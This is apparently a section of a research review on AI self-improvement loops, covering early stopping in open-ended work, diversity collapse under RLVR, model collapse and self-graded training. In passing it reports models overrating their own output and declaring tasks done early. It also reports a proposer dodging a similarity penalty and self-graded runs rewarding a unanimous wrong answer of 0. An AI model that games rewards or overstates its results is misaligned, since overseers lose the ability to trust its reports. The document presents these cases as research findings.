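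### First attempts in open-ended work

Kernels and molecules have a score, so a system can detect a poor result, but much research has no such check. The research group Epoch AI therefore tests models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Staff judge the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October the two leading models averaged 65%.

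*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met that standard on any task in the November round. On the research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas and stay with their first attempt. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This overrating is consistent with their staying with a first attempt, because a searcher that overrates what it already has will stop too soon under Weitzman's policy, even if further attempts take almost no effort. In NanoGPT runs by METR, another evaluation group, the agents that declared their task finished early may have made a similar misjudgement, though a measured score was available in those runs.

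Epoch tested the models under one set of instructions, so the results don't show whether they would have explored further if asked for five drafts and a comparison. A lack of effort and a lack of judgement would look the same in the results, but only a lack of effort is easy to fix with a prompt.

### Harnesses that keep several routes alive

Researchers in evolutionary computing, where programs improve by repeated variation and selection, met this problem long before language models. A route that scores well early takes over the population, and routes with more potential disappear before they can develop. In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards a candidate for behaving differently from those already seen. In a maze where the direct way towards the exit leads into a dead end, a search that rewards closeness to the exit gets stuck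 there, whereas novelty search stops rewarding candidates for ending up there once others have done so.

Quality-diversity methods still pursue the goal but change which candidates are kept. The developer picks a few features that distinguish kinds of solution and uses them to divide the possibilities into cells. The archive holds the best candidate in each cell, and a new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell. In the kernel search, a harness that kept only the ten fastest programs would very likely have thrown away the slow first version written for the new matrix units. With one cell per route, the harness would have kept that version as the best of its kind and could have gone back to it later.

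AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines this idea with language models. The user supplies a starting program and code that scores any modified version. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, a model proposes changes, and the scored results go back into the database. The database borrows from quality-diversity archives and from "island" methods, in which separate populations develop and only occasionally mix. DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires.

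That is good evidence that such a system can go past a solution that has worked for decades. It is weaker evidence for the archive in particular, because strong models and a very large number of scored attempts also contributed. Ran and colleagues note that an archive protects only differences that the chosen features capture, and only routes that the search has already reached. If the cells sort molecules by weight, two molecules built on different ideas can still compete for the same cell.

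Keeping alternative routes available is also not enough unless a person or the system develops them. Ran and colleagues tested PiEvo, a harness that keeps an explicit list of principles and revises it when results differ sharply from its statistical model's predictions. In the molecule task, it kept about 31 effective scaffolds, far more than ExLLM. In one run, however, 90.4% of the last 1,000 attempts followed a single strategy, building molecules around large rings, and the search stalled after about a quarter of its budget. The results were poor but predictable, so they did not trigger a revision.

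### Why solved problems get second proofs

A mathematical proof either passes the checker or fails. Once a system has a proof that passes, no other proof of the same statement can score higher, so under Weitzman's policy it should stop searching. If it continues, someone must want something more, such as a shorter argument, a stronger result or a proof of their own.

In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof settling Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP. It concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is defined by taking every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half of the products, and it can be computed quickly. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and that the number of additions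 and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than every fixed power of the table's size *n*.

According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese report on the proofs of the algebraic version of P≠NP, OpenAI's proof appeared 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic's. Both came with versions verified by the proof checker Lean. Anthropic showed that the number of steps must be at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)), where *c* is a constant. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which makes it weaker but still enough to prove the conjecture.

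It is less clear that the second proof took a different route. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's argument splits into two cases, one of which uses diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought on a first reading that the two papers were similar, with a difficult compression step followed by diagonalization in both. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the proofs share ideas but differ at some key steps. The two proofs may well count as one route by Cheng and colleagues' definition.

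Neither Aaronson nor Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), which covered the proofs on December 3, explains what led OpenAI to work on the problem. Anthropic's publication probably didn't, because less than four hours is very little time to find, write up and formalise a proof of this size, and a team that had started from Anthropic's paper would be unlikely to publish a weaker bound. It is more likely that both companies had chosen the same famous problem and were working on it at the same time. If so, two separate searches reached the same answer, which is not evidence of whether a system keeps looking after it succeeds.

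In a better-documented case, people prompted a second search because of competition. In September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company began work after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major mathematics problem. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he wrote. In a statement that Willison reproduced, OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the rival work before its release and that the proofs differed significantly, although it couldn't rule out that anonymised user data had helped improve its models.

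In two projects, the demand for something better than the first acceptable result also came from people rather than the model. Anthropic spent $100,000 in model usage on a search for weaknesses in cryptography (Willison, 2026). One of its prompts to Claude included the words "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit", and the "again" suggests that one request had not been enough. OpenAI staff chose the best of several attempts for some of the company's *First Proof submissions*, which are answers to a set of research problems in mathematics.

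### How much of the stopping belongs to the model

We can usually learn little about a model from the end of a run. The harness stops the run when the money or time runs out, as happened in both of Ju's searches, or when the agent declares itself finished and the rules allow it. Only the agent's declaration reflects the model's judgement, and a developer can refuse to accept it. Similarly, a person decided to begin the second search on a solved problem in the cases where we know the reason.

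It is harder to tell how much of a system's tendency to settle on one route comes from the model and how much from the harness or the instructions. A harness that keeps only the highest scorers will tend to narrow the search whichever model it runs, and Ran and colleagues regard this as the expected outcome. Instructions also matter, since one general warning made kernels 17% faster on average. But with the same molecules, harness, budget and hint, DeepSeek matched the best known result while Qwen got no benefit, and that difference must come from the models. Ran and colleagues never changed the selection rule while holding everything else fixed, so their results can't show what percentage of the effect comes from each cause.

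The evidence supports a rough division of causes. Instructions, budget and the harness's rules account for most decisions to end a search, and the selection rule probably accounts for much of the narrowing. The model matters most when it has to judge whether a new idea that starts badly deserves more work. Fable 5.1, a stronger model than any that Ran and colleagues tested, judged this well in the kernel search by persisting with the slower program. That was a single run, but it shows that a language model can leave a route that works without anyone telling it where to go next.

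## Does training on its own successes make a system try fewer kinds of solution?

A model can switch to another approach only if it still produces one occasionally, and training on successes changes how often it does. Diversity collapse is the shrinking of the range of solutions a model produces as training goes on. Most verifiers give every correct answer the same mark, however often the model has found it before, so the collapse comes from how training uses those marks.

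### A model with two correct routes

Suppose a model solves a problem by route A in 60% of its attempts and by route B in 5%, and fails in the other 35%. Route A is then 12 times as common as route B.

The simplest training would collect an unlimited number of attempts, discard the failures and refit the model to reproduce the rest exactly. A would rise to 92.3% and B to 7.7%. The model would never fail, and A would still be 12 times as common as B, so discarding failures alone does not favour either route. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) counts this shift from failures to successes as learning, and uses the term "collapse" only when variety shrinks among the correct solutions.

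Real training runs use few attempts per problem. With eight attempts, there is a 66% chance (0.95^8) that none takes route B, and a model refitted to exactly those eight would then lose B by accident. If the process continued with eight fresh attempts each time, one route would eventually disappear. The remaining route would be A in about 12 cases out of 13 and B in the other, regardless of which was more useful elsewhere.

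Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) favours the common route even without bad luck. It adjusts the scores, known as logits, that the software converts into probabilities. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat A, B and failure as three single choices with one logit each, and mark a correct answer 1 and a failure 0. The average mark is 0.65. The standard update, called a policy gradient, changes each logit in proportion to

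probability of the choice × (its mark − average mark).

This gives 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21 for A, 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.0175 for B and 0.35 × (−0.65) = −0.2275 for failure. A's logit rises 12 times as much as B's because the model takes A 12 times as often. The ratio between the two probabilities depends on the difference between their logits, so it grows with each update. If training continues in small steps, the probabilities develop like this:

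| Share of attempts that succeed | Route A | Route B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (start) | 60% | 5% | 12 to 1 |
| 90% | 86.6% | 3.4% | 25 to 1 |
| 99% | 97.8% | 1.2% | 81 to 1 |

Route B loses probability from the first step, although the verifier accepts it every time. The exact figures are only illustrative, because a real model chooses thousands of tokens in sequence and uses the same internal numbers for every problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) derives the same winner-takes-all behaviour for a similarly simplified model. It also shows that this behaviour is hard to reverse, because as a route becomes less likely, it turns up in fewer attempts and its expected effect on the model shrinks towards zero.

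### More reliable on fewer problems

The best-known evidence that something like this happens in practice comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They compared how base models, meaning models before RLVR, and trained versions of the same models performed on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most of the models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

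The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

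Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest school mathematics questions it had solved and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The curves crossed in the same way in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a base model's existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Part of their evidence was that the base model gave a high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two competition problems, which is weak support for such a broad claim. The crossing curves are much stronger evidence, but they show only that the trained models could solve fewer problems in total, not that the base model could solve every problem the trained models could.

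### Entropy and the predicted limit

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied variety one token at a time. They measured it by entropy,

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens and *p* is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. The quantity e^H is the effective number of options, the same measure that Ran and colleagues used to count principles within a single search.

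Cui and colleagues found that a model's test score R followed

R = −a·e^H + b,

with constants *a* and *b* fitted to the run. As entropy falls, the score rises. Once entropy reaches zero, e^H is 1 and the score can go no higher than b − a. On this account a model buys accuracy with entropy, and progress ends when the entropy is spent.

According to Leon Ericsson's summary, posted in June 2025 under the same title, the experiments covered 11 open models and three training algorithms. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

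Cui and colleagues traced the fall in entropy to the covariance between how likely a token is and how well it scores. Entropy drops when tokens the model already favours score above average, and rises when unlikely tokens do. The first effect outweighed the second throughout training, as it does with route A above. *ENVS* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer interfaces, points out that the losses also compound, because each update uses attempts from an already narrower model.

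Whether the loss of entropy stops the improvement is less clear. In the two-route example, refitting on unlimited correct attempts cuts the entropy over the three outcomes from 0.82 to 0.27 without changing the balance between A and B. Much of a fall in entropy may therefore be a sign of learning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that other researchers deliberately lowered entropy and saw scores improve, and it treats the causal question as open.

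The researchers' own remedies also moved the limit. A few tokens account for much of the loss of entropy. One remedy, Clip-Cov, leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and another, KL-Cov, penalises large changes to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for a training library that includes both methods, reports that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than in an ordinary run whose entropy had levelled off, and that it scored better on the tests. On the original curve, higher entropy goes with a lower score, so the new run must have followed a different curve. The formula seems to predict well where a particular training method will plateau, but it does not establish a ceiling for the model.

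### Why longer training helped in another study

Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *ProRL*, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model reach solutions its base model did not. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that ProRL's gains came on unfamiliar kinds of task, where the base model did badly.

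That difference may account for much of the conflict, because a change in pass@k over a set of problems reflects both the problems gained and the problems lost. Suppose a base model can solve 80 of 100 familiar problems, and training adds 5 but loses 8. The total falls to 77, even though the model has learned to solve 5 new problems. If the base model can solve only 10 of 100 unfamiliar problems, training might add 20 and lose 1, and the total rises to 29.

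Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, looked for such hidden gains by following individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, mostly early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

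They think this happens because most of the training is on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is about one in 700 trillion. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. By the end of the run, the model was solving 64.3% of the training problems in at least seven attempts out of eight.

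Nguyen and colleagues varied the training problems directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on all of them, only the easier ones or only the harder ones, and measured the change in pass@128 from the base model:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.9 | −5.1 | −1.1 |
| Easier only | −2.4 | −4.7 | −1.8 |
| Harder only | +1.1 | −0.9 | +0.2 |

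The gains from training on harder problems are small, and one of the three results is still a loss. When the researchers extended that training from 512 to 2,048 steps, overall pass@k fell because the model forgot easier problems, but pass@128 kept rising on the problems the base model had never solved. Longer training can therefore appear to help or harm, depending on which problems the test contains.

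Researchers also disagree somewhat about what counts as a "new" solution. A model that has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so "unsolvable" in these studies means only that no attempt happened to succeed. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a million to one in ten, Yue and colleagues could say that the base model already had the solution, while Liu and colleagues could say that the base model couldn't reach it. For a self-training loop, the higher chance of success matters more than this distinction, because the loop can learn only from solutions it finds within its budget.

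### Counting the solutions directly

Pass@k is an indirect measure of variety, because a model can lose nine of its ten ways to solve a problem and still solve it every time. In October 2026, d'Aliberti and colleagues introduced ModeBench, a set of tasks with many correct answers and a verifier that also identifies which solution the model found. The tasks are colouring graphs, reaching a target number by arithmetic, writing Python code, solving algebra problems and choosing ingredients under constraints.

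Their main measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. If *q* is the share of correct answers that use a given solution, this is

1 − Σ *q*².

In the two-route example, the measure falls from 14% before training to 2.4% by the time the model succeeds in 99% of its attempts. Because the measure excludes failures, a model can't improve its result just by being right more often.

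The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with three RLVR methods on each of the five kinds of task. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The largest drop was in Python, where the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after it.

They also tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, without training them further. These models answered 99.1% of the questions on the first three difficulty levels correctly, but two correct answers differed only 23% of the time. The figure was 57% for the most varied of the small models, which solved about a quarter of its problems. For each of 128 graph problems, GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight correct colourings, but on average only 1.16 were distinct. After 512 attempts at each Python problem, it had found less than 2% of the known solutions.

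We can't tell how much RLVR contributed to the leading models' narrowness, because there is no earlier version to compare them with. In algebra and arithmetic, ModeBench's verifier compares the steps of the calculation, but in graph colouring it counts two answers as different if the final colours differ, even if the same idea produced both. A model that always gives the same colouring might produce another if a user asked for one.

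### How much narrowing is necessary

Some loss of variety is unavoidable, since a model that stops making mistakes also stops producing the variety in its mistakes. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, separated the necessary loss from the rest using tic-tac-toe and three variants of it, games small enough for a program to list the best moves in each position. If a position has *n* legal moves, *k* of them best, and a player chooses a best move with probability *p*, then its entropy can be at most

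h(*p*) + *p* log₂ *k* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (*n* − *k*),

where h(*p*) is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*.

In a position with six legal moves, two of them best, a player that finds a best move half the time can have up to 2.5 bits of entropy in its choice of move. A perfect player can have up to 1 bit, by choosing equally between the two best moves. A player that starts at 2.5 bits therefore has to lose at least 1.5 bits to play perfectly. If it always makes the same one of the two best moves, it loses the last bit too, without playing any better.

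Sha and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to imitate a solver's moves. Entropy fell steeply early in training, before the model had become accurate, and ended well below the maximum possible at its level of accuracy, so much of the drop was unnecessary. Showing the model every best move in a position, instead of just one, preserved more variety. This reduced accuracy only slightly when the model reasoned before moving, but when it moved directly, it was often less accurate than the model shown one move per position.

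The model was trained to imitate a solver, not through reinforcement learning, and the games are tiny. But the setup resembles a self-training loop that keeps one correct solution per problem and trains the next model to reproduce it.

### Keeping rare routes alive

Researchers working on RLVR have tried to preserve variety by changing which problems, answers or tokens count in training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues use the number of successes in eight attempts at a problem to estimate how much that problem could still add to pass@k, and they skip it if the estimate is very small. This puts most of the weight on problems with no successes. Ordinary RLVR learns nothing from those problems, but this method scores each failed attempt −1, which makes those attempts less likely and others more likely.

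*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to sort the attempts at a problem by strategy. Each attempt's score is then divided by *f*^α, where *f* is the number of attempts that share its strategy and α is a setting between 0 and 1. At α = 1, five correct attempts that share one strategy together count as much as a single correct attempt that uses another. Unlike token entropy, the sorting model ignores differences in presentation.

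Re:Max, the method d'Aliberti and colleagues propose, stores one verified example of each solution the model finds and keeps training the model on all the stored examples equally, no matter how often it found each solution.

Another approach gives the model a bonus for exploring. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the bonus is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has already given a particular final answer to the question. An answer seen 100 times gets a tenth of the bonus for a new one. This can keep a model from settling on a wrong answer, but two routes to the same correct answer share one count, so the bonus doesn't directly reward finding the second. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) adds a term that keeps the model's probabilities more evenly spread.

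| Remedy | Variety or coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping after 5 passes instead of 20 (Chen, Zheng and colleagues) | Pass@256 on Minerva 79.4%, against 77.9% (base model 80.9%) | Pass@1 36.0%, against 38.9% |
| Skipping problems the model already solves (Chen, Zheng and colleagues) | Pass@256 on Minerva 81.1%, against 77.9% | Pass@1 37.1%, against 38.9% |
| Rewarding rare strategies (Hu and colleagues) | Average pass@k on AIME, for *k* from 1 to 256, 33.5%, against 27.3% (untrained 30.2%) | No loss of pass@1 reported |
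| Replaying each solution equally (d'Aliberti and colleagues) | 1.9 times the effective number of solutions | Pass@8 90% higher |
| KL-Cov (verl) | Entropy more than 10 times higher | Average score 2.0 points higher at 7 billion parameters, 6.4 at 32 billion |
| Exploration term (Li and colleagues) | More varied solutions | 1.0–1.3% higher on familiar tests, 1.5% on others |

Most comparisons in the table are with ordinary RLVR. The two from Chen, Zheng and colleagues are with a version of RLVR that already tries to limit diversity collapse by giving successes less weight than failures, and the one from Li and colleagues is with the strongest competing method. The tests and models differ too much to rank the remedies, but several increased variety without lowering accuracy, so greater variety does not always require lower accuracy. Some remedies have other drawbacks. Hu and colleagues used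 a 72-billion-parameter model to sort the attempts of a 7-billion-parameter one, and replay can preserve only solutions that the model has found at least once. Replay's 90% gain came from a model with half a billion parameters, which had a lot of room to improve.

Cruder methods have a mixed record. A penalty for moving away from the base model preserved variety in d'Aliberti and colleagues' experiments but usually lowered accuracy, and a similar penalty made pass@128 much worse in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Some bonuses for uncertainty speed up the collapse of entropy once it has begun, according to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report, describes a run whose entropy stayed high while its accuracy rose and fell without steadily improving.

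### When a lost route matters

A narrower model is better for many uses. In the two-route example, the model's success rate on its problem rises from 65% to 99%, and someone who wants one correct answer loses nothing. Narrowing becomes a disadvantage when only route B can solve a later problem.

If the model's preferences carry over fully to that problem, the chance that 16 attempts include at least one success falls from 56% before training to 18% after. The loop would then find fewer solutions to learn from on the problems where A fails, and its progress on them could stall while its average score was still rising. The narrowing does little harm if A or some variation of it also works on the harder problems.

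d'Aliberti and colleagues tested a simple version of this. They took eight of a model's answers to a problem, removed an option such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of the answers was still valid. Models trained with replay were more likely to have one left. Where none survived, they also needed fewer new attempts to find a valid answer than models trained by ordinary RLVR. This is direct evidence that lost variety can matter when a task changes, though the changes were small and the models were too.

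A developer can also bring back variety from outside the narrowed model. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions, unlike RLVR, raised pass@k at every number of attempts they tested. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that two models tend to settle on different answers, so a mixture of their attempts covers more solutions than either model's alone. A developer can also start each round of training from the original model, as STaR did, so that one round's narrowing isn't carried directly into the next round's starting model. Diversity collapse is therefore a plausible cause of a plateau in one training method, but a weak reason to expect a plateau across a field with many models and methods. None of these experiments followed a loop through several generations on steadily harder problems, so it is unknown how often a later model would need the approaches that training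 discards.

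## Can a system that learns from its own output damage what it learns from?

A model can lose variety even when every example it trains on is sound and every grade is correct. A self-training loop can also degrade its data, so that later models learn from worse material than earlier ones did, or corrupt its reward, so that training favours wrong answers. These last two problems can occur separately, and they need different remedies.

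### How rare cases disappear

Model collapse is the gradual loss of parts of the original data when each model trains on the output of the one before. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, treat it as a separate obstacle from poor self-assessment, because it would affect even a model that understood itself perfectly.

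Suppose one sentence in a thousand in a collection of human writing is about a certain rare disease. A model learns this proportion exactly and writes 1,000 sentences, and the next model trains only on those. On average one of them mentions the disease, but there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none does. In that case, neither the next model nor any later one has an example to learn from. If two sentences mention the disease, the next model treats it as twice as common. If each later model trains the same way, the share drifts up and down, and the disease has disappeared from the writing in 63% of cases after three generations and in 84% after ten.

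A subject that appears in 30% of the sentences would almost certainly survive all ten generations, so typical output can look normal while rare cases vanish. Writing a million sentences per generation would keep this disease in the data for a long time, but a subject found in one sentence per million would then be as likely to vanish as the disease was with the smaller sample. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for a simple statistical model that no fixed sample size prevents the drift if each generation's data replace the previous generation's.

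### Keeping the original data

Developers rarely have a reason to discard the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, found that collapse no longer occurred when each generation's output was added to the existing data.

A small calculation shows why this helps. Suppose each model has to learn one number, such as an average height, from a batch of measurements, and its estimate has a random error with variance *v*. If the next model sees only measurements generated around that estimate, it adds a new error of the same size. After *k* generations the variance is *kv*, which grows without limit. If the batches accumulate, the *k*th batch is only 1/*k* of the data and adds only *v*/*k*². The total is

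*v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...),

which never exceeds 1.65*v*, even though the share of real measurements shrinks towards zero.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, concluding that mixing real and synthetic data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small. But one of its main comparisons keeps the total at 500 examples, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. *Position* (2025), which reviews the dispute, separates the question of whether errors grow without limit from that of how much real data a model needs. Both results can then be true. In the height example, accumulation stops the error from growing indefinitely, but 1.65*v* is still worse than *v*.

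Accumulation doesn't always prevent collapse either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation works under standard statistical assumptions if the batches grow slightly over the generations, but also constructs cases that break those assumptions and in which models collapse arbitrarily fast.

These results mostly concern output that nobody has checked. A verifier removes wrong solutions, which gives the next model information that the previous one lacked. But it can't restore a rare kind of solution that no attempt contains, so a developer still needs the old data or a new source of data. If the developer has both a verifier and such data, model collapse is a weak reason to expect a training method to plateau.

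### When a model marks its own answers

Many questions have no answer key or automatic test, so some researchers grade the model's answers against each other, usually by majority vote. The model answers a question several times, and the software marks the most common answer as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) explains that this can work as long as the vote is more accurate than a single answer. If a model is right in 40% of its attempts and its wrong answers vary widely, the vote will nearly always be right.

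Training a model on its own majority vote can make it worse when one mistake is more common than the right answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that fully optimising against one round of votes multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% and other answers 25%, and each round doubles the odds of the most common one. After three rounds, the model gives the wrong answer 84% of the time and the right one 9%. If the right answer had started at 40% instead, the same training would have raised it to 84%.

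He, Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first it did at least as well as a model trained with the correct answers. Then its answers increasingly agreed with one another while its accuracy fell. The most stable settings only delayed the collapse until about step 1,000. Rewards for confidence failed too, some by making answers too short and others by making them repetitive.

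*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. A model was asked how much sucrose a solution needed, correctly worked out 68.4 grams, and then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about a spinning wheel. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed on 0.

Self-grading was much safer on small sets of problems. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, while training on 512 or more did. Scores on separate tests improved even when the votes were wrong on nearly all of the 32 problems. He, Zuo and colleagues suggest that training on so few problems changes the model too little to damage its general reasoning. Self-grading may therefore be useful for briefly adapting a model to a particular task. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, published in October 2026, still describes it as unsettled when such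 training works.

### A model that writes its own questions

R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, generates the questions as well as the marks. It starts with two copies of a model, a proposer that writes mathematics problems and a solver that attempts them. The solver answers each problem several times. If *s* is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the proposer's reward is

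min(*s*, 1 − *s*),

minus a penalty for wording that resembles other questions in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree, which should indicate a problem at the edge of the solver's ability. The solver then trains on the problems of suitable difficulty, with its own majority answers as the key, and the cycle repeats.

An ambiguous question can split the answers as well as a hard one can. A proposer can also avoid the wording penalty by changing only the story, for example by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used another model to check whether each new R-Zero question was equivalent to an earlier one, and found that the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% as training continued. With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 49.1%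 by the third iteration, then fell to 42.9% by the fifth.

R-Diverse keeps a record of past questions and penalises new ones that closely resemble any one of them or are too similar to the whole collection on average. To compare solution methods instead of wording, it has another model turn each question into a short program that solves it, and then compares the programs. It also mixes old questions into the solver's training.

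In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) instead restrict the proposer's vocabulary. They block a random 15% or 25% of its tokens, except those needed for formatting. The blocked set changes with every batch, so the proposer can't settle on a fixed template.

| Repair | Model size (parameters) | Before training | R-Zero loop, iteration 5 | With repair, iteration 5 |
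|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary dropout, 15% blocked | 4 billion | 30.1% | 38.3% | 39.3% |
| Vocabulary dropout, 25% blocked | 4 billion | 30.1% | 38.3% | 36.5% |
| Vocabulary dropout, 25% blocked | 8 billion | 38.9% | 39.4% | 43.8% |
| R-Diverse | 4 billion | 42.6% | 42.9% | 52.6% |
| R-Diverse | 8 billion | 49.2% | 53.1% | 56.5% |

The two studies used different tests and slightly different versions of R-Zero, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The R-Zero loop lost nearly all its gains at 4 billion parameters in one study but kept a gain of 8 points in the other, so performance does not always return to its starting level.

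Both repairs make the questions more varied, which seems to help. Dineen and colleagues took the last set of questions from the 8-billion-parameter runs, kept only those whose answers an outside model confirmed, and trained a fresh model on them. It averaged 41.3% with questions from the dropout run and 38.2% with questions from the ordinary run.

Neither fix makes the grading reliable. In Dineen and colleagues' runs, 56–81% of the proposer's answers were correct in the first iteration but only 32–39% in the last, with or without dropout. R-Diverse was still improving when its experiment ended, but its five iterations included only 75 training steps for the solver, and self-graded training can seem to work for much longer than that before it collapses.

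### Filtering the questions

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a strict filter on the questions could make up for an unreliable reward. Their model wrote short Python programs and predicted what each would print. The filter ran every program twice and added it to the training set only if it finished and printed the same thing both times.

The model's accuracy started at about 14%. With the filter, it reached 71% when the reward came from the programs' real output and 67% when it came from agreement among the model's own answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% with either reward. Even the reward based on real output failed, because the training set filled up with programs whose output changed from one run to the next.

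In a simpler programming language where every program has exactly one output, removing the filter did little harm to the version with the correct reward, but the self-graded version fell from 53% to 18%. Bad questions and self-agreement can therefore each ruin a loop on their own.

The self-graded loop still reached 65% accuracy when the filter let through a fifth of the bad programs, but its accuracy was 0.4% when the filter let through two-fifths. These runs lasted at most 700 steps, fewer than the 1,000 that the most stable majority-vote training survived, so they can't show that a filter keeps a self-graded reward safe indefinitely. Even without a collapse in accuracy, improvement stalled after about 440 steps because the model had little new to practise on. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs were both valid and suitably difficult.

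### Collapse with an outside grader

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, June 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on competitive programming problems rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Self-grading can't explain the collapse, because the reward came from software that ran the model's programs.

That was a single run, but smaller drops were common. In 47 training periods of up to 20 steps each, the success rate peaked at 34.3% on average and ended at 16.6%. The drop was about as large when Lin scored each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. A penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model didn't prevent collapse either.

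Stopping in time worked better. When Lin restarted training from the model saved at step 50, it succeeded 81% of the time after 20 more steps, while a restart from step 150 ended at 0%. It is less clear how much lasting harm the ordinary training did. In one evaluation, the success rate fell from 25% before training to 12.3% after five periods, but in another, models trained for five periods succeeded 41.5% of the time.

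Lin conjectures that the model narrowed around brittle patterns that had earned rewards, but did not track the variety of its solutions during training. R1-Zero, whose rewards were based on answer keys and program tests, kept improving for 10,400 steps. The collapses Lin reports are therefore better evidence of a fragile training recipe than of a general limit on learning from verified solutions.

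### What an automated laboratory can measure

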